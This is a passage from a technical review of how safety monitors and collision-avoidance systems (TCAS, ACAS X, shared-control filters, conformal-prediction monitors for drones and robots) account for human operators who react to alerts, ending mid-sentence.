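Designing for a random pilot therefore sacrificed almost no safety when the pilot turned out to be predictable, but it did add some alerts. With the linear pilot, the linear system avoided 68 near collisions per million encounters compared with the fixed-delay system, but gave alerts in about 14,000 more. The cost function weights one near collision as heavily as 100 alerts, so by that measure the extra alerts outweigh the benefit. A fixed-delay system tuned to alert equally often might have closed part of the gap. It would probably still have been more fragile, because its alert rate was the same with every kind of pilot while its near collisions more than doubled.

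Making the pilot model more realistic did not help. Even with the quadratic pilot, the linear system had slightly fewer near collisions than the quadratic one, but that difference is too small to mean much, since the standard errors averaged 10% of the estimates. The systems minimised an objective that also penalised alerts, so the quadratic system would not necessarily have the fewest near collisions.

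The systems also differed in how often they changed their advice. The ranges below cover the three kinds of pilot.

| System | Encounters with a strengthening | Encounters with a reversal, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the linear pilot | 4.3–6.0% | 6.0–7.2 |
| Optimised for the quadratic pilot | 3.8–5.6% | 8.1–12.4 |
| Optimised for the fixed-delay pilot | 4.8–5.4% | 1.8–2.8 |
| TCAS | 1.2–1.4% | 17.7–27.5 |

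Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer write that the quadratic system strengthened its advice more often than the linear one, as the plots would suggest, but their results show the opposite for every kind of pilot. The quadratic system reversed its advice more often, which fits its wider reversal region. The fixed-delay system rarely reversed its advice, presumably because it was designed on the assumption that every pilot would comply on schedule.

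These simulated tests left out sensor noise, and the other aircraft never had a collision avoidance system. All three simulated pilots came from the same models that the researchers had used to design the systems. None of the pilots deliberately did the opposite of the advisory, as the crew did over Überlingen. The models would treat such a pilot as unresponsive, with random accelerations and a 1/6 chance each second of starting to comply.

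### From the 2011 model to ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted this approach for TCAS's successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describes an early version that used the linear pilot model and kept the Bayesian estimate of compliance. This version had more advisories, so the model had 19 advisory states. In the model, the pilot responds with probability 1/6 per second to an initial advisory or a reversal, and 1/4 to a strengthening or weakening. The response to a reversal therefore takes five seconds on average, instead of three as in the 2011 paper. Katz and colleagues report that the optimisation of ACAS X uses a geometric delay.

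The cost function changed more. It assigned a penalty of 0.65 to a near collision and 0.0005 to 0.0023 to an ordinary alert, depending on the type of advisory and how fast the aircraft were closing vertically. It added further penalties for advisories that pilots would find annoying or confusing. The developers reached these figures by repeated tuning, so the figures do not measure the actual harm of a collision.

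Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer had presented not needing special rules as an advantage of their method, but some rules were reintroduced as costs that the system adds during flight. For example, reversing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it added a cost of 0.05. An infinite cost ruled out all advisories below 900 feet when descending and below 1,100 feet when climbing.

The standard table treats the other aircraft as one that accelerates at random. Asmar also computed a table that assumes the other aircraft has ACAS X and that its pilot starts to follow the advice immediately, though gently. This table reduced the risk of a near collision by about 6% when both aircraft had the system, but increased it by 8% or 25% when the other aircraft did not, depending on how precisely that aircraft reported its altitude. The benefit was small partly because the two systems already coordinate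 by radio so that one pilot climbs and the other descends.

In simulations that Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos reported in 2012, ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, a procedure the optimisation did not model. The two systems differ in many ways besides the pilot model, so these comparisons do not show how much treating the pilot's response as random contributed. The 2011 simulations remain the clearest test of that.

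### ACAS X in 2025 and 2026

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives the same kinds of advisory as TCAS, so pilots need little retraining. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022, but Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, reported that nobody had applied for approval of an ACAS Xa design by September 2023. EUROCAE (2023), the European standards body for aviation electronics, published a revised ACAS Xa standard in June 2023. In February 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed airliners to carry ACAS Xa instead of the latest version of TCAS. FlightGlobal called this the first major change in European collision-avoidance rules since 2015.

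Other versions serve aircraft that cannot climb as quickly as an airliner, and these can also advise turns. EUROCAE (2020) published the standard for ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, in December 2020. According to Unmanned Airspace, FAA equipment standards that took effect in February 2026 include radar functions designed to support ACAS Xu. The standard for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, was complete by October 2024, according to *SC147 WG75 Minutes 2024 10 03* (2024) from RTCA, the US counterpart of EUROCAE.

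ACAS Xr, for helicopters and new kinds of air taxi, is further behind. The same minutes contain a proposal to delay its standard from September 2025 to June 2026. The FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report Sagetech ND* describes flights of a prototype with radars on board and on the ground.

The need for a helicopter version became more urgent in January 2025, when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. The jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because the aircraft was too low, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that ACAS Xa and Xr could have significantly reduced the risk. In February 2026, it asked RTCA to finish the Xr standard and asked the FAA to then require the system on helicopters in the busiest airspace.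 It also wants new and existing aircraft to move to ACAS X, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by the pilots' union ALPA.

ACAS Xa also has a minimum altitude for advisories, below which even a perfectly accurate model of how pilots respond cannot help. A bill before Congress, the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026), would give the FAA 180 days to study whether to lower that altitude.

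## Monitors that expect the operator to react to them

A pilot who declines a TCAS advisory may have a good reason, such as seeing that the other aircraft will pass well clear. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) cites a study of advisories around Boston in which pilots responded as promptly and strongly as the design of TCAS assumes only 13% of the time. In 64% of cases they moved the aircraft in the advised direction, but too slowly or too gently, and in the other 23% they moved it the opposite way. Some of these pilots may have been flying under visual rules, which let them rely on what they see outside.

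A model with random delays can reproduce the slow responses, but it cannot explain why a pilot would do the opposite. Reactive models are meant to explain such choices by treating the operator as someone who weighs the alert, or the machine's correction, against everything else they know.

### One pilot, two models

Suppose a pilot in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), which would add 250 feet of separation. Without the climb, the aircraft would pass 100 feet apart in one encounter and 600 feet apart in another. Under the random-delay model, the pilot is equally likely to start climbing in both.

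Lee and Wolpert instead give the pilot a *utility function*, which scores each possible outcome. Pilots told them in interviews that they care most about avoiding a collision, then about staying on course, and that they tend to obey TCAS when unsure. The function is

u = α₁ ln(δ + d) − α₂|v − a| − α₃|T − a|,

where d is the closest distance between the aircraft, v the current vertical speed, a the speed the pilot chooses and T the advised speed. The constant δ is small. Because of the logarithm, an extra foot of separation matters most when the aircraft are close.

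With the invented weights α₁ = 10, α₂ = 0.3 and α₃ = 0.1, climbing loses 7.5 points for leaving the course but avoids losing 2.5 points for disobedience, a net loss of 5 points.

| Separation if level | Separation if climbing | Gain from extra separation | Net gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 350 feet | 12.5 | +7.5 |
| 600 feet | 850 feet | 3.5 | −1.5 |

This pilot complies in the first encounter and declines in the second. Keeping the advisory on gives the random pilot more chances to comply, but it will not change this pilot's decision unless the expected separation changes. A designer who believes the random-pilot model would therefore alert earlier, while one who believes this model might show the pilot more clearly where the other aircraft is.

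### A pilot who reasons about the other pilot

The separation also depends on what the other pilot does, so Lee and Wolpert model the encounter as a game. Their *semi network-form game* is a network of chance variables and decision variables. The chance variables follow fixed probabilities and include the positions of both aircraft, the readings of each TCAS, the advisories and what each pilot sees. The two decision variables are the vertical speeds the pilots choose, anywhere from a descent of 50 feet per second to a climb at the same rate.

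Each modelled pilot knows their own advisory and sees the true situation with typical errors of 100 feet in each horizontal direction and 20 feet in altitude. Lee and Wolpert call this a very crude model. The modelled pilots can see behind the aircraft as well as ahead and are never distracted.

Each pilot predicts the other's behaviour using *level-K reasoning*. A level-0 pilot follows the advisory with a random error of about 20 feet per second. A level-1 pilot chooses the best response to a level-0 pilot, and a level-2 pilot chooses the best response to a level-1 pilot. All the simulated pilots are at level 2, because experiments with other games suggest that people reason one or two levels deep. Lee and Wolpert claim only that the method predicts behaviour well on average, not that pilots think this way.

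The simulated pilot picks a few possible vertical speeds at random, then imagines several versions of the encounter, giving more weight to those that match what they see. Versions in which TCAS would have given different advice get no weight, so the pilot treats the advisory as evidence about the other aircraft as well as an instruction. The pilot then calculates the average utility of each speed and chooses the best. Because the pilot considers so few speeds, the choice is often adequate rather than ideal.

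The aircraft starts to respond exactly five seconds later. So Lee and Wolpert fix the timing and let the choice vary, while the random-delay model does the reverse.

### What the simulated encounters showed

Lee and Wolpert measured the closest distance between the aircraft, counting a near mid-air collision as zero, and averaged it over 1,800 encounters for each setting. Blurring the pilots' view reduced separation much faster than blurring the TCAS sensors by the same factor. They suggest this finding could help a funder choose between better sensors and better cockpit displays. However, the result partly reflects the chosen weights, because pilots who put little weight on obeying TCAS will rely mainly on their own view.

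Larger safety buffers in TCAS also increased separation. This measure makes large buffers look better than they are, because it does not penalize unnecessary alerts. As in the random-delay models, false alarms do not reduce the modelled pilots' trust in later alerts.

In another experiment, the warning system itself used the pilot model. Lee and Wolpert added a turn to the vertical advice for whichever aircraft received its advisory second. The system simulated the rest of the encounter for each of five options, from hard left to hard right, and issued the one with the greatest average separation. Separations were larger than when the system told both pilots to keep their heading. But that second system could not advise turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of predicting the pilots' reactions.

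The simulation also left out some of the most interesting reactions, because each pilot made only one decision and Lee and Wolpert discarded every encounter in which TCAS strengthened or reversed its advice. They set the parameters by hand and recommended refining the model with experimental data. They did not report whether their simulated pilots complied about as often as the real pilots around Boston.

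### A filter that corrects the driver gradually

Oh and colleagues account for the operator's reactions without predicting them. They designed their smooth racing filter to avoid the surprise and confusion that a last-resort filter can cause when it suddenly takes control.

The filter uses a safety value V(x) like the one in the worst-case game, but without the imaginary opponent. Here the margin is the distance to the edge of the track or another car. Q(x, u) is the same value if the car first takes action u. The filter accepts the driver's action if

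Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

with γ = 0.7. If V is 10, the driver may do anything that leaves a value of at least 7. At 7, the next limit is 4.9. The limit approaches zero but never reaches it, so the car stays in the safe set as long as the values are correct. With γ = 0, the driver could use up the whole margin in one step, and corrections would come at the last moment. A higher γ gives a smoother ride but changes the driver's inputs more.

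When an action fails the test, the filter tries 2,000 mixtures of the driver's action and the safest one, and picks the acceptable mixture closest to the driver's action. A search over all possible actions might find a milder correction, but it was less safe in practice because the estimate of Q contains errors. A neural network learned Q from 12.8 million steps of simulated driving, which took more than three weeks. Safety therefore depends on how well the network learned Q, and Oh and colleagues support their safety claim with experiments rather than a proof.

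The display also shows arrows for the direction and size of each correction, so drivers can distinguish the filter's actions from their own.

### The racing study

Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the smooth filter, 29 with a last-resort filter and 25 with neither. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under their assigned condition, then five more without help. The researchers told everyone that they might receive assistance in the middle session, so that expecting help would affect every group. The table shows how the smooth filter compared in that session.

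| Measure | Against no filter | Against the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | significantly less often | no significant difference |
| Collisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Sense of control | no significant difference | significantly stronger |
| Perceived smoothness | no significant difference | significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |

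The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. But it changed the driver's inputs by less, an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Drivers' sense of control therefore seems to depend more on the size of the corrections than on their frequency. The smooth filter may still have reduced drivers' sense of control somewhat, since drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings and the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

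Average ratings can also hide disagreement. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), people operated a robot remotely with several kinds of assistance. One group preferred no assistance, and another preferred assistance combined with a safety filter. Assistance without the filter got mixed reviews. The fewest collisions occurred with the safety filter alone, which neither group liked best.

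### Predicting a driver's response to the car

Many partly automated cars rely on the driver to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Existing driver monitors can detect whether a driver is paying attention. Chi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver-WM*, argue that this doesn't reveal how the driver will respond to the car's next manoeuvre, since gentle slowing and sudden braking can produce very different reactions. A car could compare manoeuvres in advance if it had a model of

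p(driver's next movements | driver's recent movements, road, planned manoeuvre).

Driver-WM uses 1.5 seconds of video of the driver and the road to predict the driver's posture over the next 1.5 seconds, as the positions of 136 points on the body, face and hands. It does not take the planned manoeuvre as an input, so it can detect braking or a turn only through the outside cameras, after the car has begun the manoeuvre.

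Chi and colleagues tested the model on 609 recorded clips. The table gives the average error in pixels, in images 1,920 pixels wide.

| Method | All clips | The 60 clips with most movement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the driver's last pose | 52.9 | 139.2 |
| Driver-WM | 71.5 | 138.0 |
| Driver-WM trained without the outside view | 71.7 | 136.9 |

Drivers sit still most of the time, so repeating the last pose works well overall. When drivers moved a lot, Driver-WM was barely better than this on average, although its advantage grew towards the end of the 1.5 seconds. The version trained without the road view predicted posture about as well, though it was worse at recognising the driver's emotions. Chi and colleagues stress that hiding the road view from the fully trained model increases its errors. This shows that the model uses the view, but not that the view makes its posture predictions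 more accurate.

They also tested whether the model could predict which 60 clips would have the most movement. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the other clips, the model caught 13 of the 60, compared with 10 when it used predicted movement alone. Large movements are not necessarily dangerous, so this is only a rough substitute for predicting a bad takeover. No car acted on the predictions. The same people may appear in the training and test clips, so the model's accuracy with a new driver is unknown.

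### Operators who change with use

An operator's reactions can also change as they get used to a system. Everyone drove without help in the last session of the racing study. The average lap times of both filter groups got worse, while the unassisted group continued to improve. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but Oh and colleagues see the pattern as a possible sign of over-reliance.

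Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed driving assistance to prevent this loss of skill. Ordinary blended control mixes the actions of the student and an expert program, with a share α for the expert. Students may then credit themselves with results that the program produced. The new method estimates how much a student could learn in each state from

expected score with help − expected score without help.

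The difference is small where the student has already mastered the task or would find it too hard even with help. On a racetrack, for example, a student may take a corner well from the usual line but be unable to recover after drifting wide. The method steers the student towards such states while aiming for a good overall result. It converts the difference into a number φ between 0 and 1 and reduces the expert's share to α(1 − φ), so that students can see the effects of their own actions.

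Sixty people tried the method on racing and parallel parking in a driving simulator. Their unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as with ordinary blending, and they had 50% fewer collisions than people who practised alone. These results are promising for training, but in normal operation a safety filter should usually keep people out of states they cannot handle.

Assistance can also distort the measurements that regulate it. Some systems adjust their help to the operator's workload. If faulty assistance disturbs an aircraft, the pilot's control inputs change, and the system may adapt to the new pattern instead of withdrawing the assistance. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, address this by continuously simulating what the same pilot and aircraft would do without help. They define workload as

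w = y² + (rate of change of y)²,

where y is the pilot's command. The simulated unassisted flight sets the acceptable range of workload, and the filter keeps the real flight close to the simulated one. Switching the assistance off always satisfies these limits.

In simulations of an F-16 with four kinds of unsafe assistance, the filter stopped the workload limits from drifting. The pilot was a simple mathematical model, and Uzun and Yildiz assume it can keep the aircraft stable without assistance. That assumption does not hold for the student who passed out in an F-16, who would have died if the assistance had been switched off.

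### More parameters and less data

The main objection to reactive models is that they need more data than designers have. A random-delay model needs one probability for each kind of advisory. Suppose a designer has 200 recorded responses, and pilots complied in 80% of them. The standard error of that rate is about 3 percentage points. Now suppose compliance also depends on whether the pilot can see the other aircraft, which of three kinds of advisory they receive, and whether they have recently had no, few or many false alarms. Splitting the data among these 18 combinations leaves about 11 responses for each, and the standard error of each rate rises to about 12 points. Data from real emergencies are even scarcer, and nobody can safely stage emergencies with unsuspecting pilots.

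The records may also fit several explanations of the operator's behaviour. A pilot who ignores an advisory may dislike manoeuvring or may think the other aircraft is far away, and the flight data can look the same in both cases.

A utility function helps with the shortage of data because the same three weights apply in every encounter, so a designer can estimate them from ordinary encounters. Lee and Wolpert add that simulated encounters cost far less than experiments with pilots, and that engineers can replace each crude part of the model as they get better data. But predictions about emergencies rest on the assumption that frightened pilots weigh their options the same way calm pilots do.

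A system can also learn about its current operator during use. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), the robot starts without knowing how the person will behave and updates its estimate as they work together. It also allows for the person being wrong about what the robot will do. This avoids the need for a large dataset, but when the first emergency comes, the robot has not yet seen how that person behaves in one.

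Oh et al. and Srivastava et al. avoid the problem by not explicitly modelling the operator's reactions. They can do this because their systems share the controls, whereas a monitor that can only warn depends entirely on how the operator reacts.

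## Whether a guarantee survives when the monitor changes behaviour

An alert is useful only if somebody acts differently because of it. But engineers usually calibrate a monitor on runs without alerts, which show how the machine fails when nobody responds. Once people respond to alerts, the machine enters different states and may fail in different ways, so those runs may no longer represent the conditions in which the monitor operates.

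The risk to a guarantee depends on the model of the operator. If the operator follows a fixed script, the monitor cannot change the operator's behaviour, so the guarantee survives. A worst-case guarantee also survives, as long as the operator's reactions stay within the assumed bounds. But if the operator reacts to the monitor, a miss rate calibrated on recorded runs may be wrong.

### Before and after the first alert

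Suppose a pilot flies the same manoeuvre twice in the same aircraft, once with alerts off and once with them on. If the pilot follows the script until an alert sounds, the two flights are identical up to that moment. The first alert therefore sounds in exactly those flights in which a silent monitor would have detected danger. The conformal bound still holds for flights that would have become unsafe if the pilot had carried on. On average, at most a share ε of these flights pass without an alert.

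The bound applies only until the first alert, so it does not cover the recovery, which may have its own dangers, or a second attempt with smaller rudder inputs.

Stopping a robot's run in response to an alert also hides how the run would have ended, as Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) note in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*. Suppose 100 flights would become unsafe if nobody intervened, and the pilots abort the 90 in which an alert sounds. The flight records then contain only the ten violations that the monitor missed, so an engineer who calculated the miss rate from them would get 100% instead of 10%. To check or update the monitor, the engineer needs runs in which nobody responds to alerts, which usually means going back to the simulator.

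### How far coverage can fall

Feldman and colleagues give a limit on how much a change in conditions can damage their warning system. Let F be the distribution of the recorded error states and F′ the distribution of the error states that occur in use. The *total variation distance* d between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that F and F′ give to any set of states. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. With N recorded error states,

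P(new error state lies in the warning region) ≥ 1 − ε − [N/(N + 1)] × (2d − d²).

(The printed theorem has ≤ instead of ≥, but the proof establishes a lower bound.)

The term 2d − d² equals 1 − (1 − d)². The rank argument relies on swapping the new state with a recorded one. One can pair draws from F and F′ so that they coincide with probability 1 − d. A swap involves two such pairs, so it makes no difference with probability (1 − d)².

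With 25 recorded error states, a target miss rate of 10% and d = 0.1, this limit allows a miss rate of up to 28%. A more direct argument gives a tighter limit. By the definition of d, moving from F to F′ changes the probability of landing in any region by at most d, so the miss rate is at most ε + d, or 20% here. The direct argument also works when F′ depends on the recorded data, a case the theorem excludes. This case matters because the monitor that changes the behaviour is built from those data.

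Only the error states affect either limit. A drone that starts farther from the obstacles but hits them in the same way has the same F. If the kinds of failure stay the same and only their proportions change, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes. For example, if the shares of two kinds of failure go from 25% and 75% to 50% each, d is at most 0.25.

Feldman and colleagues tested this with the simulated quadcopter and its hidden obstacles. They varied how often it started in the upper or lower half of the room, and so which pillars it tended to hit. They built one monitor from flights that all started in the lower half, one from flights of which a quarter started in the upper half, and one from an even mixture. Each monitor used 25 crashes and a target miss rate of 5%.

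The two monitors built from both halves kept their miss rates near 5%, however often the test flights started in each half. The miss rate of the monitor built from the lower half alone rose sharply as more flights started in the upper half. A few examples of a failure can therefore be enough for a monitor to catch it, but a monitor will probably miss a kind of failure that nobody recorded.

The limits are often far too pessimistic. In one test, a quarter of the recorded flights and all of the test flights started in the upper half. The theorem's limit on the miss rate was about 95%, but the actual rate stayed near 5%. An engineer also rarely knows d before the monitor is in use. For instance, if pilots respond to alerts by pulling up hard, some may stall. The recorded failures may not include any stalls, and the engineer can't calculate from the old data how common they will be.

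### Backing away from danger or never approaching it

Feldman and colleagues also deliberately changed a drone's behaviour. They used 25 crashes to build a warning region with a target miss rate of 10%, then gave the region to the controller in different ways.

Their preferred method leaves the original controller in charge until its planned path enters the region. A backup controller then finds the nearest safe recorded flight and steers towards it, treating the region as an obstacle. It hands control back once the drone is close to the safe flight and the predicted moment of danger has passed, or after a time limit. Two simpler methods keep the original controller throughout. One makes the region practically forbidden, and the other adds a penalty for entering it. A fourth method, from earlier research, learns to estimate risk and switches to a recovery policy when the estimate is high.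 Each method controlled the drone in 50 simulated flights.

| Controller | Flights that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Backup triggered by an alert | 14% |
| Region forbidden | 32% |
| Region entered only at a cost | 30% |
| Learned risk estimate | 50% |

Forbidding the region made the drone safer, but the region was no longer useful as a warning. It had contained about 90% of the original collisions. If the drone never enters it, every remaining collision happens outside it, so the distance d is about 0.9 or more and neither limit guarantees anything. In the simulation, the new collisions clustered around the corners of the obstacles, where the 25 recorded crashes had left gaps.

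The backup method doesn't change behaviour until the planned path enters the region, so the warning stays calibrated up to that point. The warning is also about a planned state rather than the present one, which gives the backup controller time to act.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration, because the backup controller also had recorded safe flights to follow and the two simpler methods did not. The backup also did not always work. If every alert led to a rescue, only missed dangers would end in a collision, and the collision rate would be at most 0.1 × 52%, or 5.2%. The actual rate was 14%, either because some drones crashed after an alert or because these particular 25 crashes gave a poor region. In a larger comparison, with 500 flights at each of ten target miss rates, the collision rate came close to the calculated figure. The alternatives improved little or not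 at all as the target miss rate fell. Feldman and colleagues call the calculated figure a heuristic guarantee, because the mathematics does not ensure that the backup controller succeeds.

The researchers then flew a real quadcopter 30 times in a room with a table, a lamp, a ladder and a gate. They built the region from the 52 simulated flights that one of them had flagged as unsafe, and set the target miss rate to 9.6%, aiming for failures in 5% of flights. The original controller could already avoid obstacles to some extent. Without that ability, it had crashed in almost every flight, which left no safe flights for the backup to follow.

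The 30 flights covered two starting points and three goals, five for each combination. The drone flew higher above the table than the original controller did in simulation, and it no longer got stuck near the gate or went through the ladder. The p-value, which measures how closely the current state resembles earlier errors, generally stayed below the threshold but sometimes exceeded it, which never happened in simulation with the same modified controller. In one flight it rose sharply as the drone headed for the middle of the ladder, before the drone moved to the right. Feldman and colleagues suggest that differences between the simulator and the real drone, including errors in estimating its position, are a cause.

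These flights show that the method can run on real hardware and produce the more cautious behaviour the labeller wanted. They do not measure a miss rate, and all the flights for comparison with the original controller were simulated.

### What a pilot sees before the alert

The same reasoning applies to a test pilot. If the pilot flies the rudder doublet as planned and aborts at the first alert, the monitor does not affect the flight before that alert. Its miss rate therefore stays valid, provided that the simulated aircraft and manoeuvre were realistic.

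A display that shows the p-value throughout the flight could invalidate the guarantee. With an alert threshold of 10%, a pilot who watches the p-value climb from 2% to 8% may ease off the rudder before any alert sounds. A pilot who sees the p-value stay at its minimum may push harder. In both cases, the rest of the flight differs from the simulated runs, in which every pilot applied the same inputs. Feldman and colleagues propose showing the pilot this reading, but they did not simulate a pilot who responds to it.

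When pilots ease off early, the stated miss rate no longer describes the flights they actually make. Losing this guarantee does not necessarily mean more danger, since easing off early probably makes the flight safer. Engineers could avoid the problem by hiding the monitor's number from the pilot until it crosses the threshold and showing it only to ground controllers, who would stay silent until then. Alternatively, they could calibrate the monitor on flights in which pilots saw the display. Even a hidden monitor might change behaviour, because pilots who know it is there may fly more aggressively from the start.

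### Adding the pilot to the forecast

If the pilot does react, the monitor can try to predict how. The present flight-test forecast goes directly from recent measurements o to the measurements a quarter of a second later. With a human model, it would average over the pilot's possible actions:

forecast = Σ p(h | o) × f(o, h).

Here h is a sequence of control inputs over the next quarter-second, p(h | o) is the probability that the pilot makes them, and f(o, h) is the forecast if the pilot makes them. For a reactive model, p would also depend on what the display shows.

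For example, suppose a pilot has a 60% chance of holding the rudder, which would take the sideways acceleration to 0.55 g, and a 40% chance of easing off, which would keep it at 0.40 g. The average is

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.49 g.

The average is just below the limit of 0.5 g, but the pilot has a 60% chance of exceeding it. A monitor that used only the average could therefore be misleading. An engineer could instead score each moment by the probability of exceeding the limit.

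The effect of a mistake in p(h | o) depends on where the engineer uses it. If the human model affects only the score, and the calibration flights reflect how pilots really behave, the bound on misses still holds and a poor human model only causes more false alarms. But the flight-test monitor gets its unsafe examples from a simulator. If the same human model also controls the simulated aircraft and never holds the rudder too long, as some real pilots might, the calibration data will lack the resulting failures, just as the drone's data lacked crashes from the other half of the room.

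In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) use a similar approach for robots that move among other agents. They train a generative model to produce synthetic behaviour for a given condition, such as traffic density. During use, the robot measures the condition, generates behaviour to match and calibrates its safety regions on it. For a pilot, the condition might be workload or experience. Such a method can adapt quickly without waiting for new accidents, but its calibration depends on how well the synthetic behaviour represents real behaviour.

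### From an alert to a rescue

Even when the miss rate stays valid, some pilots will respond too late. Suppose that a monitor misses 10% of dangers, and that a pilot who hears an alert has a 1/6 chance of responding at once and again after each further second, as in the model behind the airliner collision-avoidance system. If ten seconds are available, the pilot has 11 chances to respond. The probability of responding in time is

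1 − (5/6)¹¹ = 86.5%.

If this is independent of whether the monitor gives an alert, and every timely response succeeds, the share of dangers averted is 0.9 × 86.5%, or about 78%. The remaining 22% is more than twice the miss rate. The table repeats this illustrative calculation for other amounts of time.

| Time available | Pilot responds in time | Not averted, 10% miss rate | Not averted, no misses |
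|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 17% | 85% | 83% |
| 5 seconds | 67% | 40% | 33% |
| 10 seconds | 87% | 22% | 13% |
| 20 seconds | 98% | 12% | 2% |

With only a few seconds available, removing every miss would hardly help, and engineers would do better to give earlier alerts or automate the response. With 20 seconds, most of the remaining failures come from misses. These figures should not be used as estimates for flight testing, because a test pilot expecting to abort would probably respond faster than an airline pilot. Missed alerts and slow responses also may not be independent. With ten seconds available, the share not averted could range from 13.5% to 23.5%, depending on how much the two coincide.

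Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting failures and preventing their costs. They evaluated several real monitors for robot arms on the usual measures of detection and timing, and the monitors passed in 61 of 75 comparisons. They then calculated whether stopping and restarting the robot at each alarm would lower the cost of completing the task. Never intervening was at least as good in all 15 comparisons. The result depends on the costs they assumed, which did not include crashes, but it shows that a monitor can pass the usual tests and still make matters worse.

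### Recalibrating during use

One remedy is to keep adjusting the monitor as conditions change. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this for a safety filter that switches between an ordinary controller and a more cautious one. A neural network predicts how safe each action will be. After the action, the filter updates this estimate and measures how much the prediction overstated safety. It records these errors and uses them to set a safety margin that only a chosen share α of future errors should exceed. If larger errors become more frequent, the margin grows and the cautious controller takes over sooner.

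Zhao and colleagues' robot adjusted its intervals similarly, and the guarantee again covers only the long-run average error rate. With Huriot and colleagues' settings for a simulated car, including a target α of 20%, the average error rate after T steps is within 17/T of the target if the adjustment starts from that target. After 1,000 steps, the average is within 1.7 percentage points. A rudder doublet lasts two seconds, or 40 steps at the flight-test monitor's rate, and over that period the error rate could be more than 42 percentage points above the target. The average can also end up near the target despite a dangerous period if a very cautious one follows.

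In a harder simulated driving task, the car had to reach goals without hitting obstacles. The network rated the car unsafe on 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed margin, and on 20 with the adaptive margin and a target of 10%. The car reached an average of 0.8 goals per run with the adaptive margin, 1.2 with the fixed margin and 5.9 without any filter. The unsafe steps are counted by the same neural network that controls the filter, so they aren't a count of real collisions. The guarantee also limits errors relative to that network's safety estimates, and Huriot and colleagues state that it does not certify the cautious controller as safe. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) builds a controller on the same kind of update, which also maintains coverage only in the long run.

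Jadhav and colleagues' monitor relearns how to score a robot's behaviour after each run, instead of each step, based on whether the run succeeded. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task and the robot's policy changed without warning. After a change, an unadapted monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the adaptive monitor did so 66% of the time. Before any change, however, the adaptive monitor did worse than the unadapted one (56% compared with 62%).

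Their alarm threshold comes with a limit on false alarms only. After each successful run, the threshold changes by

0.05 × (alarm − 0.1),

where alarm is 1 if the run triggered an alarm and 0 if it did not. False alarms therefore raise the threshold, and quiet successes lower it. Over 1,000 successful runs, the false-alarm rate is within about two percentage points of the 10% target. In simulation it was 8 to 9% overall, but it reached 19 to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The limit does not cover missed failures.

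This rule could fail if people acted on the alarms. Suppose an operator aborts every run in which an alarm sounds. Nobody observes a successful run with an alarm, so the threshold never rises. Each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, until almost every run triggers an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues assume a passive monitor, which avoids this problem but prevents no failures.

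### Calibrating for people who react

Other researchers calibrate for reactions directly. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) explain in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that engineers generally can't set safety margins just once from recorded data, because a new margin changes the robots' paths, which changes the errors that the margin has to cover. The engineer may then need another margin.

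To address this, Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set a margin, let simulated vehicles drive with it, record how the vehicles react, and set a new margin from those runs. They repeat this until the margin hardly changes. The table shows how often another vehicle left the region where the method predicted it would stay. The last column gives results when they also retrained the prediction model in each round.

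| Simulation | Target miss rate | Calibrated once | Recalibrated repeatedly | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

Calibrating only once could therefore make the vehicles far too cautious or not nearly cautious enough. With two vehicles, the margin was larger than necessary and sometimes caused a deadlock. With three, the prediction missed four times as often as intended.

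Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies only once the process has settled. The process is certain to settle if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next margin. In the three-vehicle simulation, the margins from the version without retraining began to change again when the researchers ran it past their stopping point.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every round, including those before the process settles. They add an allowance for how much people may react to the next change:

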